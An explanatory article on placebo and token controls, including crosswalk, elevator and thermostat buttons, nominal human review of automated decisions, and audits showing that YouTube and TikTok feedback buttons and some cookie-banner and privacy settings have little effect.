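# Token and placebo control: buttons, settings and human review that change little or nothing

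## What is placebo or token control?

Placebo or token controls are buttons, settings and formal powers that give people a sense of influence but have little or no effect on the outcome. Several fields study them. Psychologists have written about the "illusion of control" since the 1970s. Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, test placebo settings in software, and lawyers ask what counts as real human involvement in an automated decision. The terms these fields use overlap only partly.

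A *placebo control* looks functional but does not produce the effect described on its label, because it does nothing or does something unrelated. By the early 2000s, most of New York's crosswalk buttons had no connection to the traffic lights, even where signs implied that they did, according to 99% Invisible's *User Illusion*. The lights changed at the same point in their cycle whether or not anyone pressed the button. Some of the city's buttons still work, which makes them *working controls*, meaning that they produce the described effect to a degree that matters to the user.

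*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which people predicted the percentile rank of high-school students on a standardized maths test. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, and one group could move each of the model's forecasts up or down by at most two points. The adjustments were real, so a participant who wanted 61 where the model gave 60 got 61. But the model missed the true rank by 17.5 points on average, so anyone who suspected a large error could correct only a small part of it. This is *token control*, a control that works, but within limits so narrow that the outcome people care about hardly changes. The researchers were looking for a way to reduce *algorithm aversion*, the reluctance to use an algorithm that is more accurate than the human alternative, especially after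 seeing it err.

An official might sign every decision that software has already made, such as refusals of a benefit. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, meaning that a human rubber-stamps the decisions of a system that otherwise runs by itself. The official has *nominal oversight*, a formal power to review, correct or stop a system, but one that changes few or no outcomes in practice. The official may sign everything because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The applicant may have *voice*, an opportunity to state a view to whoever makes the decision, without the power to decide.

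### Measuring effective control

*Effective control* is how much the outcome depends on what the person does with the control. In the simplest case, with one action and one outcome that either happens or doesn't, psychologists measure this with Δp. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* defines Δp as the probability of the outcome when the supposed cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. If pressing a button doesn't change the probability of the outcome, Δp is zero.

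Most controls have more than two positions, though, and most outcomes come in degrees. The same idea stretches to cover them:

effective control = (average outcome with the control set one way − average outcome with it set another way) ÷ (range of outcomes that matters to the user)

The natural settings to compare are the two extremes, and only the size of the difference counts. A result of 0 means the outcome is the same at both, and a result of 1 means the control covers the whole range the user cares about.

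Some office thermostats are connected to the heating and cooling system but change the temperature only slightly, as 99% Invisible notes. If such a dial can shift a room by one degree in total, and people in the office prefer temperatures from 19 to 24 degrees, its effective control is one fifth. Effective control is lower for the forecasts that participants could adjust by up to two points in either direction. That adjustment spans four points, which is about 11 percent of the range that matters if that range is the model's typical error in either direction, 35 points in all. Participants who chose the model under this limit changed its forecasts by 1.33 points on average, less than the two points allowed.

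The result depends heavily on the denominator, which is a matter of judgement. In the forecasting experiment, the bonus fell by a step for every five additional points of average error, so reducing the error by two points would often have earned nothing extra, though it could have raised the bonus of someone whose error was just above a cutoff. If a school admits everyone with a forecast of 60 or more, applicants have good reason to care whether their forecast is 59 or 61. The same control can therefore be token for most users but work for a few, and an average over all users hides this.

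The signing official never refuses to sign, so the review changes no outcome, even though a refusal would stop the decision. Comparing signing with refusing would therefore make effective control look complete. For oversight, the useful comparison is between what happens with the reviewer in place and what would happen without one. The share of decisions that reviewers correct needs careful interpretation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of desirable oversight, and a low one might simply mean that the software is usually right. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relays a list of four things an effective overseer must have: causal power, epistemic access (enough understanding of the case and the system), self-control and fitting intentions. The signing official has causal power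 but may lack the other three.

### Controls that do nothing and controls that do the wrong thing

The word "placebo" covers two different situations. CNN gives the everyday meaning, a button that is mechanically sound but has no function, such as the one at the crosswalk. The other is a control that changes something, but not what its label says. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) put a slider with seven positions and a label about popularity above a Twitter feed. In the working version, each position showed threads from one band of popularity, measured by the likes on a thread's first tweet. In the placebo version, the software shuffled all the threads, divided them into seven equal parts and showed one part at each position. Moving the slider still changed which posts a participant saw, but its position was unrelated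 to how popular they were.

According to Hsu and colleagues, researchers in human–computer interaction call it a placebo when an interface implies a function but the system either does not perform it or behaves randomly.

A distinction from psychology separates the two cases. *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios* (Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock, 2023) contrasts two ways of measuring actual control. The older "difference" metric, which is similar to Δp, measures how much more likely a person is to get the outcome they want by responding one way rather than another. The "make-a-difference" metric, from a 1992 paper by Nickels and others, measures only whether the choice changes what happens. The 2023 paper gives the example of a child who must pick one of an adult's closed hands. The child's choice makes a difference if only one hand holds a candy, even though the child has no idea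 which, but not if both hands do or neither does. The make-a-difference score is the share of all pairs of options whose outcomes differ. With three options, two of which lead to the same result, two of the three pairs have different outcomes, so the score is 67 percent.

The dead crosswalk button scores zero on both metrics. The shuffling slider has seven positions, and each of the 21 pairs of positions gives a different set of posts, so it scores 100 percent on making a difference. It scores zero on the difference metric when popular posts are the wanted outcome, because no position makes them more likely on average. The user can influence which posts appear but cannot steer toward popular ones. The outcome in the numerator of the formula above therefore has to be the one on the label (popularity, waiting time, temperature), or a randomizer will count as a working control.

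It also affects how easily people can detect a placebo. Someone who suspects a crosswalk button can leave it alone and see whether the light changes, but someone who tests the slider by moving it sees the feed change at once, so the slider seems to work. Shuffling may also have an effect of its own. Hsu and colleagues worried that random order might please people by showing them more varied posts, so they gave one group a shuffled feed with no slider to separate the effect of shuffling from the effect of believing in the setting.

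### What people believe about their control

*Perceived control* is how much influence a person believes or feels they have, regardless of their actual influence. Psychologists have long distinguished it from effective control. *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) sorts more than 100 terms using a distinction between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Crossing effective with perceived control gives four combinations.

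Actual control and the belief that one has it can both be high or both be low. Dietvorst and colleagues let one group see the model's forecasts and use them as freely as they liked. Its members knew they could change the forecasts, and they moved them by 8.18 points on average. Another group had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Those who chose to use them still entered their own forecasts for all twenty students, but these entries did not affect their pay. They had reason to know this, because the experimenters had made them type a sentence saying that they could not change the model's estimates.

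The classic placebo combines low effective control with high perceived control. 99% Invisible, citing a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that some buildings pair a dummy thermostat with a white-noise generator that imitates a fan, so that an office worker who turns the dial hears something and assumes it works. The reverse, high effective control with low perceived control, gets less attention. In a comment on the 99% Invisible article, a reader from Pittsburgh describes a dangerous intersection near the museums where the walk signal comes only if somebody presses the button. Visitors don't know this and end up running across in front of cars. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that underrating a control can also do harm.

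Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, produced all four combinations of having control and claiming it in one experiment. Their 48 participants made circular movements with a hidden hand while watching a dot on a screen. On half the trials the dot followed the hand, and on the other half it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants claimed control on 88 percent of the trials where they had it and on 36 percent of those where they did not. They made these false claims when the replayed movement happened to resemble their own, rather than because they had an inflated opinion of their own powers, which is the usual explanation. A model with only this sensitivity to chance resemblance accounted for about two thirds of the variation in bias between participants, and adding a general tendency to claim control did not improve it.

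People also feel more control over an outcome when it happens often, even if their actions don't affect it. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events* explains that people report some control over a happy face that appears on 75 percent of key presses, whichever key they press, but little or none if it appears on 25 percent. A crosswalk is an extreme case because the light always turns green eventually, so a pedestrian who presses the button and waits never sees it fail.

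Having a choice does not always make people feel powerful. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred unless it actually made that outcome more likely. The evidence supports a weak link between actual and perceived control. Cramer and colleagues had students pick a letter that would supposedly decide whether they did a boring task for 2 minutes or for 20, without telling them which letter meant which. Students choosing between an A and a B, where their pick determined the length of the task, rated their control at about 26 percent. Students choosing among four identical As, where their pick had no effect, rated it at 22 percent before choosing and 26 percent after. Across all 496 students, the correlation between actual and perceived control was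 only 0.14.

Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes a similar pattern in a 2011 experiment by Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore. People overestimated their influence when a mouse click changed the screen's colour 15 percent of the time or never, and underestimated it when the click worked 85 percent of the time. Moore writes on Many Co-Authors, a site that documents where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, that Gino handled all the data files for that paper. He adds that a direct replication of the second of its three studies largely reproduced the original results. Part of the pattern is arithmetic in any case, because people can only overestimate their control when they have none and only underestimate it when it is complete.

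### Design, neglect and overselling

A control can be ineffective because someone wanted it that way, because nobody maintained it, or because someone overstated what it did. These cases may feel the same to the user, but they raise different ethical questions.

The dummy thermostat is ineffective by design. A landlord or manager installed it, or had it disconnected, so that people would believe something false. Hsu and colleagues discuss one possible justification for such deception, "benevolent deception", which the user would endorse. Their example is a user with an eating disorder who keeps searching for dieting videos and asks the platform for more like them. The platform might quietly ignore that request. They think such cases are rare. People use social feeds for many purposes, including news, and a setting that misleads them about what is popular can make them worse at judging a source.

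Most of New York's crosswalk buttons became placebos through neglect, and nobody set out to fool pedestrians. The buttons worked when engineers installed them in the 1960s, but heavier traffic and automated signals later made most of them obsolete, and removing them would cost the city millions. The question is what upkeep and candour the city owes to people who still follow the signs. Another reader of the 99% Invisible article points out that elderly and disabled pedestrians may struggle to reach a badly placed pole for nothing, and suggests a sticker saying "disconnected", which would cost far less than removal. Neglect can also become design, because officials who know that the buttons don't work are making a decision when they leave the signs up.

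An oversold control does less than the company claims, but it may still do something useful. Facebook had a setting that restricted data sharing to "Friends Only", but the company still shared the data with third-party apps that those friends used. Hsu and colleagues note that a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. One can find such a mismatch by comparing the claim with what the setting does, and the company can fix it by making the setting do more or by claiming less.

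Token control can be described truthfully to the people who are given it. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants exactly how far they could move the forecasts and had them type out the limit before they chose. An objection to offering that kind of control has to rest on something other than a lie, such as the purpose of the person who offers it.

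## Do crosswalk buttons, elevator buttons and office thermostats work?

Crosswalk buttons, elevator buttons and office thermostats all work in some places and not in others. The evidence that many are fake is fairly good for crosswalk buttons in New York but much weaker for elevator buttons and thermostats.

### Crosswalk buttons

A crosswalk button is a switch. Pressing it interrupts a low-voltage current to the controller that runs the lights, and the controller then registers a "call" for a walk signal (Noyce and Bentzen, 2005). One press is enough, and the City of Klamath Falls tells residents in *How Do Pedestrian Push Buttons Work?* that kicking the button or pressing it repeatedly won't get them across any faster.

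Whether the call matters depends on how engineers have programmed the controller. A *pedestrian-actuated* signal waits for a call before it shows the walk sign. Many such signals keep the main road green until somebody presses the button or a car on the side street trips a sensor. A *fixed-time* signal gives every direction its turn and shows the walk sign on a set schedule, so a call has no effect. Engineers can turn a working button into a placebo by changing the programme, without altering the button itself. Philadelphia does this every night on Roosevelt Boulevard, a fast and dangerous road. According to Saksa, in *Streetsplainer*, the buttons there work by day, but at night the lights stop traffic at regular intervals to slow drivers down, whether or not anyone wants to cross.

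In New York the change was permanent. In the *New York Times* report *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button*, Luo (2004) dates the city's first actuated signal to about 1964. The number of cars entering Manhattan each day rose from about 750,000 in 1975 to more than 1.1 million in the holiday season before the article appeared. As side streets filled up, cars tripped the sensors constantly, so the buttons became mostly unnecessary. They also interfered with computer timing. NYC DOT, the city's transportation department, explains in its *Exclusive Pedestrian Signal Phase Treatments Study* (2017) that neighbouring intersections share a cycle, typically of 60, 90 or 120 seconds, to move traffic efficiently from one to the next. A pedestrian who could change the timing at one corner would put it out of step with the others.

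The city had switched off most of the buttons by the late 1980s but left the signs up. A deputy commissioner told Luo that removing the buttons would cost $300 or $400 per intersection, or about $1 million in all. He thought the city always had a better use for the money. 99% Invisible reports a higher cost, in the "millions".

According to city figures in Luo's article, 3,250 buttons remained, and more than 2,500 of them did nothing. The deputy commissioner said that buttons worked at 750 locations, where the walk signal never comes without a press or a waiting car. The newspaper checked more than 30 intersections and found only one working button. If all those intersections had buttons, about seven should have worked, going by the city's figures. The working buttons may have been mostly in places the reporters did not visit, or the city's count may have been out of date.

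Ten years later the numbers were much lower. A city spokeswoman told ABC News, in *Why the Crosswalk Buttons in Your City May Not Work* (2014), that about 100 buttons worked, or only about 9 percent. Her department estimated that about 1,000 intersections had decommissioned buttons. CNN, also citing the department, includes the 100 working buttons in a total of 1,000. The ABC figures mix buttons with intersections, but by either count roughly one in ten buttons worked. Prindle Institute (2016), an ethics centre, was still giving the older figure of more than 2,500 deactivated buttons.

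The city does not appear to have published a newer count of these buttons, but it does count its accessible signals, which have their own buttons. NYC DOT's *Accessible Pedestrian Signals Program Status Report* (2021) lists them at 955 intersections at the end of that year. The city has more than 11,900 intersections with traffic lights, according to an undated CBS News report. Pressing an accessible signal's button produces a spoken "wait" and a slow beep. When the walk sign comes on, the button vibrates and a rapid beep or a voice announces it, according to NYC DOT's *Accessible Pedestrian Signals*. Pressing the button may not help a sighted person cross sooner, but a blind person can use it to learn when the walk sign is on. The city has committed to installing these signals at every intersection, so a button that doesn't change the timing is increasingly likely to have this other use.

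Practice varies in other cities. Transport for London told CNN that pressing the button calls the pedestrian signal in most cases, although some crossings respond only at certain hours and others change automatically but need a press for the accessible features. ABC reported that nearly all of 200 signals in Dallas ran on fixed timing. In the Chicago area, the walk signal may never come without a press, according to a state traffic official quoted in a post by maryereynolds (2006), *Does Pushing The Walk Button Really Work?* The official said that the state and the city reconnected the buttons when they updated the signals. CNN lists Seattle among the cities with placebo buttons, but Seattle Department of Transportation's *One Push of the Button Will Do* (2010) states that most buttons there do request a walk signal.

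People also misjudge buttons that work. Philadelphia's chief traffic engineer told Saksa that on a 60-second cycle the wait after a press can be anything from one second to 59, which hides the connection between the press and the light. *An Evaluation of Illuminated Pedestrian Push Buttons in Windsor, Ontario* (Huang and Zegeer, 2001) describes how residents kept reporting working buttons as broken. At some of the Windsor crossings, the walk sign appeared only after a press, but the press did not shorten the wait or lengthen the crossing time. Whether such a button counts as a placebo depends on whether the pedestrian thinks it controls the sign or the wait.

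### Does confirming the press make pedestrians wait?

Windsor responded to the complaints by installing buttons with a small orange light that comes on after a press. Huang and Zegeer filmed seven crosswalks before and after the change. Ron Van Houten and three colleagues tested a button with a light and a sound at two busy intersections in Miami Beach and published the study in 2006. The University of Florida's *Miami-Dade Pedestrian Safety Project* (2008) gives the full results. Van Houten's team installed the buttons at different times at the two sites, and behaviour at each site changed only when that site got its new buttons, so weather or traffic is an unlikely explanation.

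| Before → after | Miami Beach, 41st Street | Miami Beach, 16th Street | Windsor, seven crosswalks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal cycles with pedestrians in which someone pressed | 33.8% → 58.1% | 41.8% → 54.2% | 32.4% → 32.0% |
| People who waited for the walk sign after a press | 51.2% → 72.5% | 82.1% → 85.9% | 72.3% → 67.8% |
| All pedestrians who crossed against the signal | 70.4% → 52.6% | 59.7% → 51.7% | not reported |

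The effect on waiting was large at one Miami Beach site and small at the other. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Signs and Signals* gives a starting figure of 72.3 percent for the second site, which would make the gain there about 14 points instead of 4. In the university's significance test, the change was right at the usual threshold. That fits the smaller gain, because a 14-point rise among so many pedestrians would have been clearly significant.

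In Windsor the light had no clear effect on whether people waited, possibly because they could not see it well. City officials did say they received fewer calls from people who wrongly thought a button was broken. The Federal Highway Administration rates confirming buttons as highly effective, based on three intersections in Miami and Las Vegas. It notes that the sound matters more than the light in bright sun, when the light can be hard to see. Huang and Zegeer add that the new buttons did not shorten the wait. The Miami team varied the wait at two other crossings by changing how long drivers were guaranteed a green light. At one crossing, 98 percent of the people who pressed the button waited for the walk sign when the guarantee was 30 seconds, but only 64 percent did when it was two minutes. At the other, the share fell from 82 to 61 percent. The comparison is rough because the streets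 differ, but a faster response seems to change behaviour at least as much as a confirming light or sound.

Almost all of this evidence concerns buttons that work. The exception is one Windsor crossing where the walk sign came up in every cycle, whether or not anyone pressed the button. After the light was installed, someone pressed in 49 percent of cycles, up from 39, and 61 percent of people waited after a press, up from 57. Only the increase in pressing met the study's lenient threshold for significance. Data from one crossing isn't enough to show whether a lit placebo button makes people more patient, and Saksa found no study that had tested the question directly. Ellen Langer, the psychologist known for her work on the illusion of control, told CNN that such buttons may make people safer by keeping their attention on the street, but that is conjecture.

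### Elevator door-close buttons

The claim that door-close buttons do nothing comes partly from the elevator industry. Karen Penafiel, head of the trade association National Elevator Industry, told the *New York Times* that working buttons had gradually disappeared since the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, according to the CBS News article *'Door Close' Buttons On Most Elevators Don't Actually Work*. The law requires the doors to stay open long enough for someone with crutches or a wheelchair to get in. Her colleague Kevin Brinkman told CNN that firefighters, emergency personnel and maintenance workers can override the delay with a key or a code. The button is therefore a placebo only for people without that access.

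But CNN describes the button as doing nothing "unless the allotted boarding time has been reached", which suggests that a press might do something afterwards. If the minimum is five seconds and the building sets its doors to close after eight, a connected button could save up to three seconds, but it would save nothing if the doors were set to close after five. A spokesperson for Otis, the world's largest elevator manufacturer, was less categorical than the trade association, telling CNN that the building code or the customer determines whether the button closes the door sooner. The button is more likely to work outside the United States.

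The 1990 law can't be the whole explanation either. In 1986, The Straight Dope asked elevator companies and repairmen about door-close buttons and concluded that "a significant percentage" did nothing, as quoted in *Placebo Buttons* (2013), a post on the personal blog Eric's Binary World.

None of these sources gives a figure for how many elevators are affected. The trade association is well placed to know what its members install, but its statement describes the effect of a rule and isn't based on a published sample. It would be simple to time the doors of a few hundred elevators with and without a press, but no such survey seems to exist. On this evidence, it is reasonable to believe that most American door-close buttons don't speed up the doors for passengers, though any percentage would be a guess.

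### Office thermostats

In many large buildings, the wall thermostat is only a sensor that sends the temperature to a central controller. Depending on the system's settings, its dial may give people full control, let them adjust the temperature within a narrow range, or do nothing. CNN reports that hotels commonly limit the range to save energy, and that some thermostats have an optional "placebo function".

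The popular claim that many office thermostats are dummies goes back to an article by Jared Sandberg in the *Wall Street Journal* on 15 January 2003. NPR's *Morning Edition Returns* (2003) repeated it the same day in a 29-second item. PLANSPONSOR's *Thermostats Give Office Workers "Cold Shoulder"* (2003) summarised the article's estimates. Richard Dawson, an expert, thought that as many as 90 percent of office thermostats were dummies, while other experts put the figure at about 2 percent. These guesses differ by a factor of 45, so neither deserves much weight.

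Ten weeks later the trade paper ACHR News (2003) asked visitors to its website whether they had ever installed a dummy thermostat. Of the 70 who replied, 51 (73 percent) said yes. This was a small group who chose to answer, and people with a good story about a fake thermostat had more reason to reply. The survey also counted installers rather than thermostats, so a technician who had fitted one dummy among hundreds of real ones would still answer yes. It shows that the practice existed among several dozen people in the trade, but not how common dummies were in offices.

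Later press reports contain similar testimony. A contractor told The Spokesman-Review that his firm had installed fake thermostats, and a building engineer in Texas told Knight Ridder Newspapers, in *THERMOSTAT Who controls the temperature in your office?*, that he had installed some for their psychological benefit. The reports are not fully independent, because Dan Int-Hout, chief engineer at a maker of air-conditioning equipment, is one of the main sources for ACHR News and also calls dummies "a standard tactic" in the Knight Ridder article.

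The installers' stories do show that some dummy thermostats were installed deliberately to stop complaints. Greg Perakes, an HVAC instructor, told ACHR News about a shop employee who always complained of being hot. His team gave her an air-driven thermostat whose tubing ended inside a steel beam. She heard it hiss whenever she adjusted it, and she never complained to them again. Another respondent, Langless, described an office where staff asked for more heat in the morning and less in the afternoon. The maintenance team mounted a dummy next to the real thermostat and gave the floor manager the key, and the service calls stopped.

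It is hard to tell how much the dummy thermostat achieved in such cases. In the second one, staff had to ask their manager for permission to change the temperature, so some complaints may have gone to the manager instead of the maintenance team. The team had also just reprogrammed the system, which may have reduced complaints too. Int-Hout doubted that the trick lasts ("Sooner or later they figure it out") and warned that complaints can point to a real fault, such as cold air collecting at floor level, which a dummy would not fix.

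Some installers fitted dummy thermostats to protect equipment. A technician who looked after a visiting room had lost two compressors because people kept turning the thermostat down to 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He moved the real control into the duct and left the wall unit working only as a thermometer. He said people went on happily adjusting it, and no compressor failed that summer.

The thermostat is the only one of the three devices for which people have said on record that they installed a fake to keep someone quiet. New York's nonworking crosswalk buttons are left over from an older way of controlling traffic. If the trade association is right, the elevator door-close button stopped being useful to most passengers largely because of an accessibility rule, and building owners still need it for emergencies and repairs. Occupants may suspect the wrong person of ordering a fake thermostat.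 A manufacturer's representative told ACHR News that the building's owner must know about any dummy, but according to PLANSPONSOR, in some leased buildings even the companies renting the offices don't know.

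## Which software settings have little or no effect?

Software settings are harder to check than crosswalk buttons, because a feed changes every time someone opens it, whatever they pressed the day before.

Settings can disappoint people for different reasons. Some are *inert*, which makes them placebo controls. Others are *too narrow* and work only on one page, for a short time or for part of the data that the label seems to cover. These are token controls if the user mainly cares about the rest. Others are *misunderstood* because they do what the company says but users expect something else.

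### How outsiders test a setting

Researchers outside a company usually can't read its recommendation code, so they compare accounts. They give two accounts the same history, use the control on only one, and count the unwanted items each receives. The difference between the counts is the effect of the control.

The test needs the second account because a feed can change by itself. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran automated accounts that watched many videos on one political or religious topic. Some of these accounts then only reloaded the homepage, and the share of recommendations on their topic rose by about a third on average. The rise was not statistically significant, but a user who saw it after pressing a working button could easily conclude that the button had failed.

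To give two TikTok accounts the same history, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, recorded the messages that the app sends to the company about what an account has watched. They rewrote the messages so that they seemed to come from a new account, then sent them again. To check the method, they made four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos. The copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three fresh accounts did.

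Researchers can isolate a button's effect by having a bot press it and do nothing else, but few people use an app that way. An audit with bots can also find no effect from a button that does work for people. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Data obtained under European privacy law suggested that TikTok's recommender may have ignored some of the bots' explicit actions.

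### YouTube's feedback buttons

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, is the largest test with real users. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each of them to one of six groups. Five groups got an extra "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube. In four of them, pressing it sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or removal from the watch history. In the fifth, the button was a placebo that did nothing. The sixth group got no extra button.

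Mozilla explains that people in the placebo group also rejected videos, so their later recommendations show what YouTube would have offered without feedback. The study counted a recommendation as "bad" if it resembled a video that the same person had rejected. Research assistants compared 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model estimated the similarity of the rest.

Liu and colleagues used 140 bots, one of which failed. Each watched 40 videos on a single topic: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the political right. To undo the effect on its recommendations, it then carried out one strategy 40 times, such as pressing "Not interested" on the first unwanted video on the homepage. If the homepage had none, the bot reloaded the page. The researchers collected the top ten recommendations before the bots watched the videos, after they watched them and after they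 carried out the strategy. They also surveyed American adults about the buttons and adjusted the answers to match the age and gender of YouTube's users.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average fall in unwanted homepage recommendations (Liu and colleagues) | US adult users who knew of the control (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |
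| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones | 94% |

The studies found similar results for "Don't recommend channel", but their results differ most for "Not interested", which was the least effective control in Mozilla's test and the most effective in the test that used bots.

The number of presses is a plausible reason. The bots pressed "Not interested" up to 40 times in one sitting, all on the same topic. In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, only 6,147 of the 22,722 participants rejected any video, and they made 30,314 rejections in almost seven months, or about five each, on whatever topics annoyed them. If YouTube treats "Not interested" as a weak hint, one press will have little effect, but 40 on the same topic may have a large one.

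Blocking a channel should take only one press, which would explain why the two studies found similar effects for that button. Consistent with this, after the bots used the channel button, at most 2 percent of their homepage recommendations came from channels they had used it on, and nearly all the remaining unwanted videos came from other channels. But neither study varied the number of presses, so this explanation is still a guess.

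The volunteers also kept using YouTube, and Liu and colleagues point out that some may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected, or pressed YouTube's own buttons as well as Mozilla's. Either would make the groups look more alike and the buttons look weaker. The bots did neither. The researchers also measured the bots' results straight after the last press, whereas Mozilla followed its volunteers for months. One volunteer's watch history included a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough. Two months after the volunteer removed it, YouTube was still recommending videos with almost the same title, about other people and other foods.

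The effect also depends on where a recommendation appears. None of the bots' strategies significantly reduced unwanted recommendations beside a video that was playing. After 40 rounds of "Not interested", the share there was still 44 percent for the political left and went from 40 to 48 percent for antitheism. Liu and colleagues think these recommendations depend more on the current video than on the user's earlier actions. Mozilla collected recommendations from both places, so its percentages may partly reflect recommendations that the buttons do little to change.

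Neither set of figures is precise. For the bots, each percentage for one topic and one strategy is based on 50 recommendations, collected from five bots. Mozilla's volunteers chose to install a tool for investigating YouTube, and Mozilla's percentages come from pairs of videos that it considered high-risk. Mozilla also overstates its result by calling the effect of the buttons "negligible" in its summary, although the channel button prevented 43 percent of bad recommendations. According to DataEthics, 39.3 percent of the people Mozilla surveyed felt that the controls made no difference at all. Mozilla says on its website that these people are right, although its experiment shows that they are partly wrong.

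A YouTube spokesperson defended the controls by saying that they "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because that could create echo chambers, 9to5Google reports. The label "Not interested" is vague enough to allow this reading, since it may refer to one video or to everything like it. Mozilla suggested that YouTube tell users that the channel button will reliably reduce videos from that channel, but that similar channels may still appear. That would fix the misunderstanding without changing the recommendations.

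Forty-four percent of American users had never noticed YouTube's "Not interested" button, which sits in a drop-down menu on the homepage, so it was no use to them. Liu and colleagues report that Mozilla's volunteers were more than twice as likely to give feedback when they had a clearly visible button. Simply Secure, a design organisation that reviewed YouTube for Mozilla, found that some of the pages it suggested for changing recommendations, including the Settings page, did nothing to change them.

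### TikTok and the newer sliders

TikTok's recommendations rely heavily on what people watch, so skipping a video is also a way to control the feed. Kaplan and colleagues compared skipping with the "Not Interested" button for three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. Their bots first searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching only those on the topic. Between 38 and 45 percent of the videos in this feed were on the topic, compared with 1.5 to 8.5 percent for bots that skipped everything. The researchers then ran copies of the accounts that had watched the topic through another 200 videos to try to get rid of it.

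In a preliminary test, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching it, 16 percent for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". The last share was not significantly different from that of an account with no history of interest in cooking, even though the bots watched each cooking video before marking it. In the main experiment, the button worked better than skipping in ten of 15 runs, and the other five showed no significant difference.

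The researchers then tested what they call "relapse", in which bots that had been rejecting a topic started watching it again. They warn in the abstract that feeds can fill up again once an account merely stops showing disinterest, which is a weaker condition than the one they tested. Compared with accounts that kept rejecting the topic, the relapsing bots received significantly more of it in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in five of 15 after using the button. A feed should respond this way when someone's tastes have changed, but this seriously limits the control for someone who is trying to stay away from betting videos and watches a few in a weak moment.

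Many TikTok users say that the "Not interested" button doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues accept that these complaints can be consistent with their own result, because an effect can be statistically clear and still smaller than people expect. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people try to shape their recommendations, found that 21 participants marked posts "Not interested" expecting to stop similar posts from appearing, which made it the most common explicit method. The button is also hard to find on TikTok, since users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

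*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports that the follow action did not seem to work on TikTok's website when the researchers tested it, even for accounts that were not bots.

Kaplan and colleagues did not test TikTok's keyword filters or the option to refresh the feed. In November 2025 TikTok announced a slider for seeing less AI-generated video, and a month later Instagram began letting users view and edit the topics that shape their Reels, its short videos. No independent audit of either of these newer controls seems to exist, so for now the only claims about their effect come from the companies. Testing the AI slider would be harder than testing a cooking filter, because researchers would need a reliable way to tell which videos are AI-generated.

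### Privacy settings

A feed setting that fails leaves visible evidence, but a person who refuses tracking usually can't tell whether the website kept collecting data. Researchers therefore have to inspect what the site stores in the browser.

*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos, 2020) examined European websites whose cookie banners follow a common advertising-industry standard, under which the banner records the visitor's answer in a form that advertisers can read. On 27 sites the "reject" button was a placebo, because the banner recorded consent even after the visitor had clicked it. On 141 sites the banner recorded consent before the visitor had answered.

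*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024) suggests that the problem is much wider. Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues built software that operates cookie banners and ran it on 97,000 websites. They estimated that 65.4 percent of the sites offering a way to refuse probably collected data from people who had refused. The earlier study checked how banners recorded the answer, while this one checked which cookies the sites used afterwards. A site can record a refusal correctly and still set a tracking cookie. The estimate depends on software correctly guessing each cookie's purpose, so the result for any single site is less certain. Refusing may still have reduced tracking on some of these sites.

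Facebook's "Friends Only" setting hid posts from strangers but not from apps that friends used. A separate setting on another page controlled those apps' access, so someone could choose "Friends Only" and still share data with companies they had never heard of. The US Federal Trade Commission, which reached a settlement with Facebook in 2019, objected that "Friends Only" did not prevent this sharing.

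Users who had switched off Google's "Web & App Activity" setting sued because Google still received data about them from other companies' apps that contained Google's software. Google argued that it had respected the setting and that the data was not linked to anyone's identity. In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco sided with the users on two of their three claims and awarded them about $425 million. Google said it would appeal.

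### What users think the settings do

Companies often say that a user misread a setting, and sometimes they are right. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) asked 75 people whether each of 35 Facebook settings existed, when 24 did and 11 did not. The average participant got 23 right, one fewer than they would have got by answering yes every time. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident in their answers but no more accurate.

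The researchers then watched 36 people look for settings on their own accounts. When asked to delete their account permanently, ten chose "deactivate", which only suspends it. Eight of the ten thought this would delete the account, and the other two believed Facebook offered no way to delete it. During the study, Facebook moved the two options next to each other. None of the four participants who saw the new layout made the mistake, which suggests a simple remedy, though four people are too few to prove that it works.

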